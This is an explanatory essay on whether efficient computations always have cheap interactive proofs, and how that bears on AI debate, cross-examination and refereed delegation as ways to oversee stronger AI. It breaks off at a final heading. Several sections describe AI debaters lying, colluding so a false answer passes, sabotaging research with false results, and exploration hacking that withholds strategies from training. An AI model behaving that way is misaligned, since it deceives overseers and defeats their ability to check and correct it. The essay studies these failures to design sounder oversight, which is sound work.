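# AI oversight by debate if some efficient computations have no cheap interactive proof

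## What would it mean for an efficient computation to have no cheap proof?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and communication a computation needs. One branch studies how a weaker party can check an answer from a powerful but untrusted party without redoing the work. In an interactive proof, the two parties follow a script of questions and answers, after which the weaker party accepts or rejects the answer. Computer scientists invented interactive proofs in the 1980s for reasons unrelated to AI. AI safety researchers have since taken up the idea, because a person who supervises an AI system more capable than any human expert is in the weaker party's position. One well-known proposal for such supervision, debate between two AI systems, is based on interactive proofs.

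Some interactive proofs require little computation from both the prover and the verifier. Nobody knows whether every efficient computation has such a proof. If some do not, an AI system could carry out those computations quickly, but no quick way of questioning that system alone would confirm the result and rule out every possible way of cheating.

### Time, memory and depth

The size of a task is n, the length of its input in bits. A computation runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^5. Complexity theorists call such a computation "efficient", and they write P for the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Considering only yes-or-no questions loses little generality, because a claim about a longer output can be split into claims about single bits, such as "bit 40 of the output is 1".

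There are two standard ways to describe a computation. In the first, a machine runs for T steps and uses S bits of working memory, called space, which excludes the input because that is stored separately and is read-only. A configuration is a full snapshot of the machine's memory and state at one step. The second describes the same computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine one or two earlier bits into a new one. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates in which each needs the output of the one before, so depth is roughly the time the computation would take with unlimited processors. Adding up a million numbers takes about a million additions but only about twenty layers of them, because processors can add pairs of numbers at the same time, then pairs of the results. Scrambling a password a million times leaves extra processors idle, because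 each round needs the output of the last.

Suppose a program reads an input of n = 2^20 bits, about 128 kilobytes, runs for T = 2^40 steps, a little over a trillion, and uses S = 2^20 bits of working memory. Each step changes a small part of the memory, and both the place and the change depend on what the previous step wrote. Almost none of the steps can run in parallel, so the depth is near T. A long task for an AI agent, in which each move builds on the last, has roughly this structure. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, model a language model's work as a machine of this general kind. The natural-language instructions are the program, and the string of tokens it produces is the record of its steps.

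Two variants of the example each change one feature. The shallow variant has the same 2^40 gates but a depth of only 2^10, so the trillion operations fall into about a thousand layers of about a billion each. The low-memory variant takes as many steps as the original and is just as sequential, but it never holds more than S = 2^10 bits in memory.

These numbers stand for rates of growth. In the original, T is n^2 and S is n; in the variants, the depth or the memory is the square root of n. The example ignores constant factors, as complexity theorists do when they state bounds. It also ignores slow-growing factors, which matter at this size. When n = 2^20, the square of log n is 400 while n^0.1 is only 4, although n^0.1 is larger for large enough n. The example is therefore useful for comparing 2^20 with 2^40, but not for predicting how many seconds a protocol would take.

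### Provers, verifiers and two kinds of soundness

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that a claim is true. The verifier may toss coins and base its questions on the results. The protocol must be complete and sound. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover (one who follows the prescribed strategy) convinces the verifier with high probability, say at least 2/3. Soundness means that if the claim is false, a cheating prover convinces the verifier with only low probability, say at most 1/3. The exact thresholds hardly matter, because repeating the protocol reduces the error. For example, if a protocol always accepts true claims and accepts false claims half the time, the probability that a false claim passes all of 40 independent runs is less than one in a trillion.

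Statistical soundness holds against every cheating prover, even one with unlimited computing power. Computational soundness holds only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time, and only if some hardness assumption is true, for example that nobody can quickly find two inputs with the same cryptographic hash. A protocol with only computational soundness is called an argument, a technical term unrelated to the everyday word. Designers want the honest prover's running time to be low, but this is separate from how long a cheating prover can run, which statistical soundness does not limit.

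Talking to an untrusted party can help someone check a claim that has no obvious short written proof. Suppose the claim is that, in a group of 2^10 people, no four all know one another. The input is a table of who knows whom, 2^20 bits long, and the obvious check goes through about 2^40 ways of picking four people. Four names would be enough to quickly disprove the claim if it were false, but there is no obvious short written proof if it is true. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) describes an interactive proof for claims of this kind, built on the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan.

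It works by turning the count of foursomes into algebra. Ten bits pick out one person, so forty bits pick out four, and there is a polynomial P in 40 variables that equals 1 when those four people all know one another and 0 otherwise. The prover's claim becomes that P, summed over all 2^40 settings of its variables to 0 or 1, gives 0. The parties do their arithmetic modulo a large prime. Then:

1. The prover leaves the first variable free, sums P over all the others, and sends the verifier the resulting polynomial in one variable.
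2. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and at 1 add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random number r, fixes the first variable at r, and takes the polynomial's value at r as the new claimed total.
3. They do the same for the second variable, and so on through all forty.
4. With every variable fixed, the verifier computes P at that single random point by itself and compares.

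If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so a random r almost always turns the false claim into another false claim, and this continues until the last step, where the verifier catches it. With m variables and a prime p, the verifier misses a false total with probability at most m·d/p. Here m is 40 and d is 3 (each person belongs to three of the six pairs in a foursome), so a prime near 2^61 keeps that probability below one in 10^16. The verifier's work is close to the size of the table, 2^20 bits, and the honest prover's work is polynomial.

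This claim has the same input length as the sequential example, and the obvious way to settle it takes about as many steps. It is easy to check because the 2^40 terms of the sum don't depend on each other. In the sequential example, one wrong step can flip the output, and every later step may follow correctly from the error. If the prover wrote out all 2^40 steps and the verifier inspected 2^20 of them at random, the verifier would have about a one in a million chance of finding the one wrong step.

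### Debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for a limited human to judge a stronger AI. Two AI models defend opposed answers to a question and attack each other's case, and a human decides who won. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read a whole document for every training label. In complexity terms, debate is a proof system with two competing provers. The 2018 paper showed that a polynomial-time verifier can use it to settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory and any amount of time. In a later version, doubly efficient debate, the honest side needs only polynomial time. The guarantee depends on one of the two models arguing for the truth.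 *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this amounts to having one of the powerful models on the verifier's side, whereas oversight matters most when nobody knows which models to trust. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore returns to proofs with a single prover, which protect the verifier even when the only AI involved is lying.

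### The hypothesis

A doubly efficient interactive proof is a single-prover protocol with a near-linear-time verifier, a polynomial-time honest prover and statistical soundness. The hypothesis is that P contains at least one exception:

> Some yes-or-no question in P has no interactive proof that combines a near-linear-time verifier, a polynomial-time honest prover, and soundness against every cheating prover, however powerful.

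The protocol may be designed specifically for the question. The verifier knows the whole program, and only the input grows. Even so, the hypothesis is that every protocol for this question fails at least one requirement.

Near-linear time is n times a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Goldreich deliberately leaves the corresponding term, "almost linear", vague. It can mean strictly n times some power of log n, or more liberally cover a series of protocols whose verifiers run in time n^(1+ε), with ε as close to zero as one likes.

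The hypothesis depends on this limit on the verifier's time. If the verifier could take any polynomial amount of time, the hypothesis would be false, because the verifier could ignore the prover and run the program. In the sequential example T is n^2, so a verifier with n^2 steps needs no help. A near-linear verifier has about 2^20 steps, which is enough to read the input and do a little with it, but only about a millionth of what the program takes. Any exception must be a question that no algorithm can answer in near-linear time, since the verifier could answer the others without a prover. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, shows that P contains such questions.

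Not every paper uses "doubly efficient" so strictly. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, allow the verifier any running time polynomial in n. This suits their main theorem, which covers computations of up to n^(O(log n)) steps. That is more than any polynomial, so a polynomial-time verifier could not rerun them. For a computation of n^2 steps, the same allowance would make the proof pointless, because the verifier could rerun the computation itself.

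The statement also specifies statistical soundness because a computation with no cheap proof may still have a cheap argument, a protocol that is only computationally sound. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, every question in P has a cheap argument. Goldreich traces these protocols to one by Joe Kilian.

The hypothesis is also weaker than it may sound, because a single exception makes it true, and that exception could be an artificial problem that nobody would want solved. Many questions in P would still have proofs that can be checked in near-linear time, including the one about foursomes. The hypothesis also allows a somewhat slower verifier for the exceptional question. A verifier that runs in time n^1.5 would take 2^30 steps on the sequential example, which is too slow to count as near-linear but still a thousand times fewer steps than rerunning the program.

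### No fast verifier, or no fast honest prover

A question could be exceptional in two ways. It may have no near-linear verifier, meaning that every verifier that fast either rejects some true claims or accepts some false ones too often, no matter how much computing power the honest prover has. Or a sound near-linear verifier may exist, but the honest prover would need more than polynomial time to answer its questions.

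These two cases have different consequences for oversight. If the honest prover is the bottleneck, giving the AI more computing power helps, at least in principle, because the human's side of the protocol is already efficient enough. If no near-linear verifier exists, a stronger AI does not help, and the remaining options are to let the verifier work longer, accept computational soundness, or use something beyond a single prover.

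If the best available protocol for a task has a hopelessly slow honest prover, that is only weak evidence that every protocol for the task must have one. Better design has already removed this obstacle for computations that need little memory. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020) compares the honest prover's running time in successive protocols for a polynomial-time computation with memory S. In the first general protocols, from around 1990, it was n raised to a power that grew with S. A protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, first published in 2008, reduced it to a polynomial times 2^S, which is still a number of more than 300 digits for the low-memory variant of the example, where S = 2^10. The protocol of Reingold and colleagues then made it polynomial, provided that S is a small enough power of n. The verifier's time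 had been modest from the start, near-linear in n plus a polynomial in S.

A link between how fast a verifier can run and how much memory it takes to answer the original question suggests that there may be no near-linear verifier.

### An open question

Nobody has proved or refuted the hypothesis. Reingold and colleagues ask which problems have doubly efficient interactive proofs, and answer the question for problems that need little memory. Goldreich lists as open whether every problem solvable in polynomial time with linear memory has such a proof. The sequential example, with T = n^2 and S = n, falls in this class. The protocol of Chen, Hong and colleagues does not settle Goldreich's question, because its verifier's time is still an unspecified polynomial in S.

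AI systems have solved so many old problems since October 2026 that any claim of this sort needs a fresh check. None of the results made public between October and early December settles the question. The largest batch came in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, on 6 October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 families of results from that batch under theoretical computer science, and none is about cheap proofs for polynomial-time computations. The closest result simulates a simple one-tape machine in memory that grows as the two-fifths power of its running time, but it supplies no proof system. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, singles out L = BPL, the theorem that coin tosses add no power to computations with logarithmic memory, but those computations already had cheap proofs. The refutation of the Exponential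 Time Hypothesis, which Fortnow discusses in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT. It bears indirectly on the foursome example, because the hypothesis was one reason to believe that searching for large groups of mutual acquaintances is slow. In late November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, a proof of VP ≠ VNP (the algebraic cousin of P ≠ NP) and a theorem on two-message quantum interactive proofs. The last result is about proofs, but it allows the verifier polynomial time.

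A proof of P ≠ NP would leave the hypothesis open, because the hypothesis is about differences inside P. Aaronson now expects such a proof before long, while Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), doesn't expect one in his lifetime.

The question has stayed open for good reason, since either answer would prove a famous separation between complexity classes. Every highly parallel computation already has a cheap proof. If some computation in P had none, P would therefore differ from NC, the class of problems that a reasonable number of processors can solve in very few parallel steps. If instead all of P had cheap proofs, all of P would fit in near-linear memory, because a machine can solve any problem with a cheap proof in that much memory. PSPACE contains problems that need more, so P would differ from PSPACE. Neither separation is in the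 October catalogue or in Aaronson's November account.

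## Does debate itself need a cheap single-prover proof?

Debate does not need an efficient single-prover proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorems on doubly efficient debate use no single-prover proof, so they hold whichever way the open question is resolved. The proofs are also short. They work because a second prover reruns the computation and finds the mistake, which a verifier facing a single prover lacks the compute to do.

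### What counts as a debate protocol

The debate has two provers, A and B, and a verifier, V. All three know the program M and its input. A claims that M's answer is yes, and B disputes this. While it runs, M may query an oracle, a black box that stands for human judgement or some other outside source.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a protocol by three numbers: prover time, verifier time and queries. The honest strategies for A and B must run within the first, V must run within the second, and V may put at most the third number of questions to the oracle. The protocol must also meet two conditions:

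- **Completeness:** if the true answer is yes and A follows the honest strategy, V accepts with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- **Soundness:** if the true answer is no and B follows the honest strategy, V accepts with probability at most s, whatever A does.

Here c is more than 1/2 and s is less than 1/2. "Whatever" includes strategies that need unlimited computing power. In the two theorems below, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins. V does not have to be told in advance which side is honest.

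Debate differs from a single-prover proof in its soundness condition, which assumes that an honest B is present whenever A lies. B has enough time to redo the whole computation, but V does not. For the debate to be doubly efficient, prover time must be polynomial in n, verifier time must be at most linear in n and in the length of a query, and the number of queries must grow more slowly than n, ideally not at all.

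### The halving protocol

The first protocol narrows a dispute about T steps down to a dispute about one step:

1. A states the configuration in which M ends, which must show the answer yes. A is now claiming that M gets from its starting configuration to this one in T steps.
2. A states the configuration halfway through.
3. B says which half is wrong, the one before the middle configuration or the one after it.
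4. A and B repeat steps 2 and 3 on the half that B picked, until it is a single step long.
5. V checks whether M really goes from the first of the two remaining configurations to the second in one step.

A small example shows how B can expose a false claim. A program starts from 3 and repeats one step eight times: it squares the number, adds 1 and keeps the last two digits. It goes through 3, 10, 1, 2, 5, 26, 77, 30 and 1, so the correct result is 1. Suppose A claims that the result is 5, and gives 57 as the number after four steps. The second half of this claim is true, because 57 does lead to 5 in four steps, by way of 50, 1 and 2. But B runs the first four steps from 3, gets 5 instead of 57, and picks the first half. A now has to give the number after two steps, and truthfully says 1. B picks the two steps from 1 to 57, and A has to name the number in between. If A says 2, B points to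 the step from 2 to 57. If A says 16, which does lead to 57, B points to the step from 1 to 16. Either way, V checks that one step and sees that A is wrong.

The general proof is similar. If A's original claim is true, A runs M and always states the true middle configuration. Both halves are then true, so B's choice makes no difference. The last claim is about a correct step, and V accepts it.

Suppose the claim is false, so M does not get from configuration z to configuration z' in t steps. Whatever middle configuration A states, at least one half of the claim must be false, because if both halves were true, M would get from z to z' in t steps. B runs M from z for t/2 steps. If M does not reach the stated middle, B picks the first half. Otherwise the second half must be false, and B picks that one. Each round therefore leaves A defending a false claim that covers half as many steps. After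 log T rounds (all logarithms here are to base 2), A is defending a false claim about a single step, and V rejects it.

This holds however much computing power A has. In the example, A had to work backwards from 5 to find 57. For a program that is hard to run backwards, this could take an enormous search. A prover with unlimited computing power could do that search but would gain nothing from it, because no middle configuration makes both halves of a false claim true.

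Brown-Cohen and colleagues state in Theorem 5.1 that if a machine answers a question in time T with memory S, the question has a debate protocol with prover time O(T log T), verifier time O(S log T) and O(1) queries. O(T log T) means at most a constant times T log T, and O(1) means at most a constant. The verifier V reads one configuration of S bits in each of log T rounds, then checks one step, which may include a query to the oracle. Each of B's reruns is half as long as the one before, so together they take about T steps. The extra factor of log T in the provers' time comes from keeping track of the machine's position.

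In the sequential example, T is 2^40 and S is 2^20. The debate has 40 rounds, and V takes 40 × 2^20 steps, or about 4 × 10^7. Each honest prover takes about 40 × 2^40 steps, or 4 × 10^13. V would need as many steps to run the program itself, so debate cuts V's work by a factor of about a million. V's time is also near-linear in n, so debate covers every problem solvable in polynomial time with linear memory. Goldreich's question about single-prover proofs is still open for this class.

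### How the opponent replaces algebra

In the sequential example, B sends V only 40 bits, one per round. Together they give the address of an error, which takes B trillions of steps to find. V doesn't have to trust the address, because if A is honest, every address leads to a correct step and a lying B can't do any harm.

Without B, V would have to choose a half itself in each round. V doesn't have enough compute to run either half, so it can do no better than choose at random. If A is lying, it can make sure that only one half is false each time, so V has a 1/2 chance of picking the false half in each round. The chance of picking it in all 40 rounds is 2^-40, about one in a trillion. V would have to repeat the protocol around a trillion times to have a good chance of catching A, which would take longer than running the program.

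A single-prover proof has to get around this without anyone telling V where the error is, and the known general methods use algebra to do it. In the sum-check protocol for the foursome example, V never learns which of the 2^40 terms the prover has misrepresented. In effect, the algebra spreads a single error so widely that V can expose it with random questions.

This is much harder for a long chain of dependent steps. According to Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, the single-prover protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum takes d times a power of log s rounds for a circuit with s gates and depth d. The verifier's time is also d times a power of log s, plus near-linear work to encode the input. In the sequential example d is close to 2^40, so the verifier saves nothing. If the hypothesis is true, then for at least one computation in P, no method,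 algebraic or otherwise, can do B's job efficiently enough.

### Cross-examination

In the halving protocol, V needs many more steps when a computation uses a lot of memory. If the program in the example used S = 2^30 bits instead of 2^20, V would need about 4 × 10^10 steps, roughly 40,000 times the length of the input.

A better halving protocol could not remove this dependence on memory entirely. In an ordinary debate, the two sides take turns, everyone sees every message, and V reads them all. A machine can work out who would win by going through all the possible exchanges one at a time and reusing the same memory, so it needs little more memory than a single exchange takes up. If V runs in near-linear time, the messages are short enough for this whole search to fit in near-linear memory. Ordinary debates with a near-linear verifier are therefore limited to questions that can be answered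 in near-linear memory, as single-prover proofs are. It is not known whether P contains any question beyond that limit.

Cross-examination gets past the limit because V no longer reads everything. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced it in 2020 for debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted it to debaters that run in polynomial time:

1. A writes out the whole transcript, meaning the bit that M writes at each of its T steps. The last bit is the answer.
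2. B names a step t where A's bit is wrong, and the earlier positions that step t depends on.
3. V looks up only those bits, redoes step t, and accepts A's claim if the bit at t is correct.

If A's answer is wrong, A's transcript differs from the true one at the last position, so there is a first position where the two differ. Everything before it is correct, including the bits that this step depends on, so A's bit is not the one that M would write. B finds the position by running M once. If A is honest, every position B could name passes the check.

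By Theorem 5.3, any question that a machine can answer in time T, with oracle queries of length l, has a debate protocol with cross-examination that takes prover time O(T log T), verifier time O(l log T) and O(1) queries. These bounds don't depend on the memory S, so the theorem covers every question in P. If the program in the example sometimes makes oracle queries of l = 2^10 bits, about 128 characters of plain text, V takes 2^10 × 40, or about 4 × 10^4, steps. That is a thousand times fewer than in the halving protocol and too few to read the whole input, so V looks up only the few input bits it needs. The provers still take about 4 × 10^13 steps. If A must find a solution as well as defend it, as when an AI proposes a plan, A states the solution first and the debate is about the program that checks it.

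Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, apply the same idea to circuits and count the bits V has to read. A writes down the value of every gate, and B names one gate. V reads the gate's address, which takes log s bits for a circuit of s gates, and then three more bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For 2^40 gates, that makes 43 bits. No debate could reduce this very far, because V has to read at least log n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, which is 20 bits in the example.

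The circuit version also handles programs whose use of memory depends on their data. In such a program, a dishonest B could name an outdated memory entry as the one step t depends on. A circuit's wiring is fixed and known to everyone, so V can see which two values feed into a gate. Converting a machine's T steps into a circuit takes about T gates, times a small power of log T.

### Why the transcript has to stay fixed

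These small numbers depend on A being unable to change the transcript once B has objected. In the squaring example, A's false transcript might be 3, 10, 1, 2, 57, 50, 1, 2, 5. B objects that 2 does not lead to 57. If A could change its answer, it could say that the number before 57 was 16, and that step would pass. If B then objected that 1 does not lead to 16, A could go back to 2. Each answer would pass a check of one step, even though no single list from 3 to 5 would pass a check of all eight.

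V can't catch A doing this by comparing the answers with the original transcript, because the transcript is a trillion bits long and V has not read it. Instead, V asks separate copies of A, which cannot communicate, about one position each. A copy that is given only the question "what is the fourth number?" has no information about which step B has objected to, so its answer can depend only on the position. Because each position has one answer, cross-examination gives V random access to a fixed text. V can look up any part of it without reading the rest, and A can't revise it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that an overseer can do this with language models by running several copies of the model, or by asking the same copy again after removing the earlier messages from its context.

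The halving protocol does not need separate copies because a configuration contains everything that the later steps depend on. Once A has stated a configuration in full and V has read it, A has nothing left to reinterpret. This requires V to read 2^20 bits in every round.

### Refereed games

The idea of competing provers is much older than AI debate. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) find it in 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, a model of computation in which two sides in effect take turns making choices. Kol and Raz credit Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz with refereed games, in which two provers with unlimited computing power defend opposite answers and exchange private messages with an efficient verifier.

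According to Kol and Raz, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed in *Making Games Short* (1997) that these games decide exactly the questions in PSPACE when they have one round, and exactly those in EXP, the questions a machine can answer in exponential time, when they have polynomially many. Single-prover proofs with a polynomial-time verifier can decide only the questions in PSPACE. Nobody knows whether EXP is larger than PSPACE, so nobody has proved that the second prover adds anything at this scale either. Similarly, competing provers can provably handle all of P with a near-linear verifier, but nobody knows whether a single prover can.

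The EXP result also suggests that if a verifier can check exponentially many steps in polynomial time, it should be able to check polynomially many steps with very little communication. According to Kol and Raz, Aaronson and Wigderson showed that every question in P has a protocol with competing provers in which the number of rounds and the number of bits exchanged are both powers of log n. Aaronson and Wigderson's setting splits the input between two communicating players.

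Kol and Raz combined competition between provers with the algebra of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. For a circuit of depth d, their protocol takes r rounds and d^(1/r) bits of communication, times a power of log s. With d = 2^40 and four rounds, d^(1/r) is 2^10, while the corresponding factor in the single-prover protocol is 2^40. The verifier must also evaluate an algebraic encoding of the input at one random point, which takes near-linear time. Honest provers run in polynomial time, and a dishonest prover has only a small chance of success, however powerful it is. This is a second way to cover all of P with a near-linear verifier and one honest prover out of two, and it needs no extra copies of either prover. But the provers must not be able to talk to each other, and the powers of log s may be large in practice.

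### Refereed delegation

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) describe a protocol for cloud computing. A weak client gives the same job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. The protocol works for any efficiently computable function and takes a logarithmic number of rounds. They also built a prototype, Quin, that does this for ordinary Windows programs.

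If two servers start from the same state and report different results, there must be a first step at which they differ. The client finds it by binary search, much as in the halving protocol, but compares cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from the configurations, so the servers don't have to send whole configurations. With 256-bit hashes, 40 rounds with two servers take about 20,000 bits, compared with 4 × 10^7 in the halving protocol. The client then redoes the one step on which the servers disagree.

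Hashing replaces cross-examination here, because it also commits a server to one fixed text that the client has not read. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) describes how to arrange the hashes in a tree over the whole record of a computation. The client can then check any one entry against a short summary in time O(log T + log S). In the example, the two logarithms add up to 60.

Hashing is vulnerable to a server that can find two different texts with the same hash, because the server could switch between them, as A did between 2 and 16. In the similar protocol of *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), such collisions are the only way to get a false step past the check. A server with unlimited computing power could find them, so the protocol has only computational soundness. Cross-examination's guarantee holds even against unlimited computing power, but only if the overseer can keep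 the copies apart.

Some computations don't need hashing. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol with statistical soundness for highly parallel computations. At the time, every known one-round protocol with a single server had only computational soundness.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses refereed delegation for training and running neural networks. When two companies return different results for a training job, the referee finds the training step where the two runs diverged, then the operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee redoes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The whole system, with at least two companies doing the same work, uses less than ten times as much computing as running the program once. Arun and colleagues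 estimate that producing a cryptographic proof of the same work takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the program itself. For a fairly small network of 125 million parameters, a proof for one training step took about 15 minutes.

This comparison works only if honest parties get identical results. On real hardware they often don't, because chips add numbers in different orders and round differently. Arun and colleagues had to write a software library that fixes the order, which slowed a model of about a billion parameters by around 60%. *Refereed Learning* (2025) calls refereed delegation simpler and significantly more efficient than delegation to a single server, but notes that known protocols are designed for fully specified, deterministic computations whose input the verifier can read in full. The two debate theorems above also assume a deterministic program and oracle, though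 Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a separate protocol for steps that involve chance.

### When the opponent cannot rerun the computation

In all these protocols, the honest opponent finds the error by redoing the work. It can't do that if A's case is a large tree of claims and sub-claims that nobody can evaluate in full. A dishonest debater may then be able to produce a flawed case quickly, while the other side has no quick way to find the flaw. AI safety researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Doubly efficient debate avoids it by requiring a computation that an honest debater can carry out in polynomial time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this as covering a more limited class of problems than the original debate proposal.

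Li and colleagues show how much an opponent can still do by sampling. Suppose A says that a claim is true because most of the published papers on it, two-thirds of them, are correct and support it. If at most half really are correct and support it, A must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, so B has at least a 1/4 chance of finding an error by checking a random paper from A's two-thirds. But if A says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority, and B might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let B win by showing that A's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors.

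If B picks a false sub-claim with probability 1/ρ at each level, and the tree has d levels, B follows the lie to the bottom with probability ρ^-d. The debaters must repeat the debate roughly ρ^d log n times to catch A reliably. Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least on the order of ρ^d queries to find the flaw. B is then in a similar position to the verifier who tosses coins in the halving protocol, although ρ^d can be far smaller than the number of claims in the tree. For a question in P with a known program, B doesn't have to sample, because it has enough compute to run the program.

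## What is lost when no honest second AI can be relied on?

In the halving protocol, B has enough time to run the program and so can find A's false step, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. If A's answer is false and B picks the wrong half, the remaining claim is true and every later check passes. V then accepts the false answer, because it can't distinguish this debate from one in which A was right.

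Chen and colleagues want to avoid debate because, they argue, it needs two AI models with the same computational abilities and a proper incentive to debate, and one of the two must be truthful. Cross-examination also requires that separate copies of a debater cannot communicate. A single-prover proof needs none of this because it is sound against every possible prover. The hypothesis therefore matters to debate mainly because it limits what an overseer can fall back on when one of these conditions fails.

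### Truthfulness, ability and incentives

Chen and colleagues worry most about the truthfulness condition. They point out that the original debate proposal relied on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win. That may be false in general, but the doubly efficient debate theorems prove something close to it for any computation with a known program: the honest side can always win. On a yes-or-no question, one of two opposed answers is always right. The debater who holds it will play honestly if it wants to win and can run the program, so in this setting truthfulness follows from the other two conditions.

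The ability condition also requires only that B can run the program, not that it matches A. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in doubly efficient debate a dishonest debater gains no advantage from exponential resources. But B's chance of catching a lie falls quickly once it has too little compute to run the program. Suppose that in the sequential example, where T is 2^40, B can run only 2^30 steps. For the first ten rounds the disputed stretch is too long for B to rerun, so B has to guess which half is false, as V would without an opponent. By the time the stretch is short enough to run, B has about one chance in a thousand (2^-10) of still being on the false part.

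Recent experiments vary the strength of the judge, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the honest debater is much weaker than the dishonest one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the same debater throughout, so the capability gap varies only with the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trains models with feedback from an AI judge, found that extra turns of debate help more when the judge is weak. Training with three turns and a weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with two turns and the standard judge.

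The protocol has no safeguard if B's incentives favor A winning. B can then let a false answer stand by picking a half that is true, such as the one from 57 to 5 in the squaring example. B can do this without exchanging secret messages or agreeing on a plan with A.

Two AIs that see the same messages and work toward the same result are equivalent to one prover that writes both sides of the debate. If an open debate protocol still rejected their false claims, with honest debaters running in polynomial time and V in near-linear time, it would be a doubly efficient interactive proof. If the hypothesis is true, at least one question in P has no such proof, so no open debate with these running times can withstand collusion between the debaters on that question.

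### Can training supply the honest opponent?

Debate's proponents hope to train an honest opponent rather than assume one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It predates Chen and colleagues' paper by a year, so it is not a direct reply, but it addresses the same worry.

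The developer trains the agent by having it debate, and has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that fraction small.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

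The doubly efficient debate theorems bear mostly on claim 2, while collusion and poor incentives matter for claim 1. Buhl and colleagues are especially concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it does not want humans to know about. Training could then stabilize and look finished even though the debaters had never made their best arguments. One proposed test is to hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to get robust guarantees of this kind, and that their overall case is not strong with current techniques.

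A single-prover proof would make exploration hacking much less dangerous. A prover that holds back its best moves may fail to convince V of something true, which makes it less useful, but it cannot get V to accept something false. In a debate, A can get V to accept false claims if B holds back its best moves.

A statistically sound proof also gives a different kind of guarantee, which covers each claim that V accepts. Even if all four claims in the safety case hold, the developer knows only that most of the agent's answers are right. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their case to low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to do serious damage, and reset the agent's data centre regularly so that errors cannot build up. A guarantee for each claim would matter most where a single false answer could be disastrous, and the safety case does not work in those settings.

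Other parts of the safety case would be just as hard with a single prover. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with a hypothetical process that would go through every possible argument and counterargument and ask simulated human judges about each, which would take too much computation to run. They need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that the process gives true answers. People have systematic biases, and a model simulating the judges might collude with the debaters to misreport the judges' views. Even a proof that the process would output "yes" would therefore not show that "yes" is true. Chen and colleagues' approach has a similar limit, since the computation must be specified before their verifier can check it. They leave open how to check tasks that nobody knows how to describe as a computation.

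Their protocols also have the gap that the hypothesis describes. The statistically sound ones build on existing doubly efficient proofs, and their verifier's time grows with the depth of the computation, so they save the verifier no time on the sequential example. The case for avoiding debate on deep computations therefore needs either better proofs or a cryptographic assumption.

The two sides of this disagreement are connected through the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where most of Buhl's co-authors work and which also supported Chen and colleagues' research through its Alignment Project. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, which sets out its research agenda, the institute calls debate one of the most promising methods of oversight but says that every existing debate protocol falls short in some way. It notes that in prover-estimator debate, one player needs more computing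 power than the other by a certain factor, so equal ability would not be enough.

### Copies that cannot communicate

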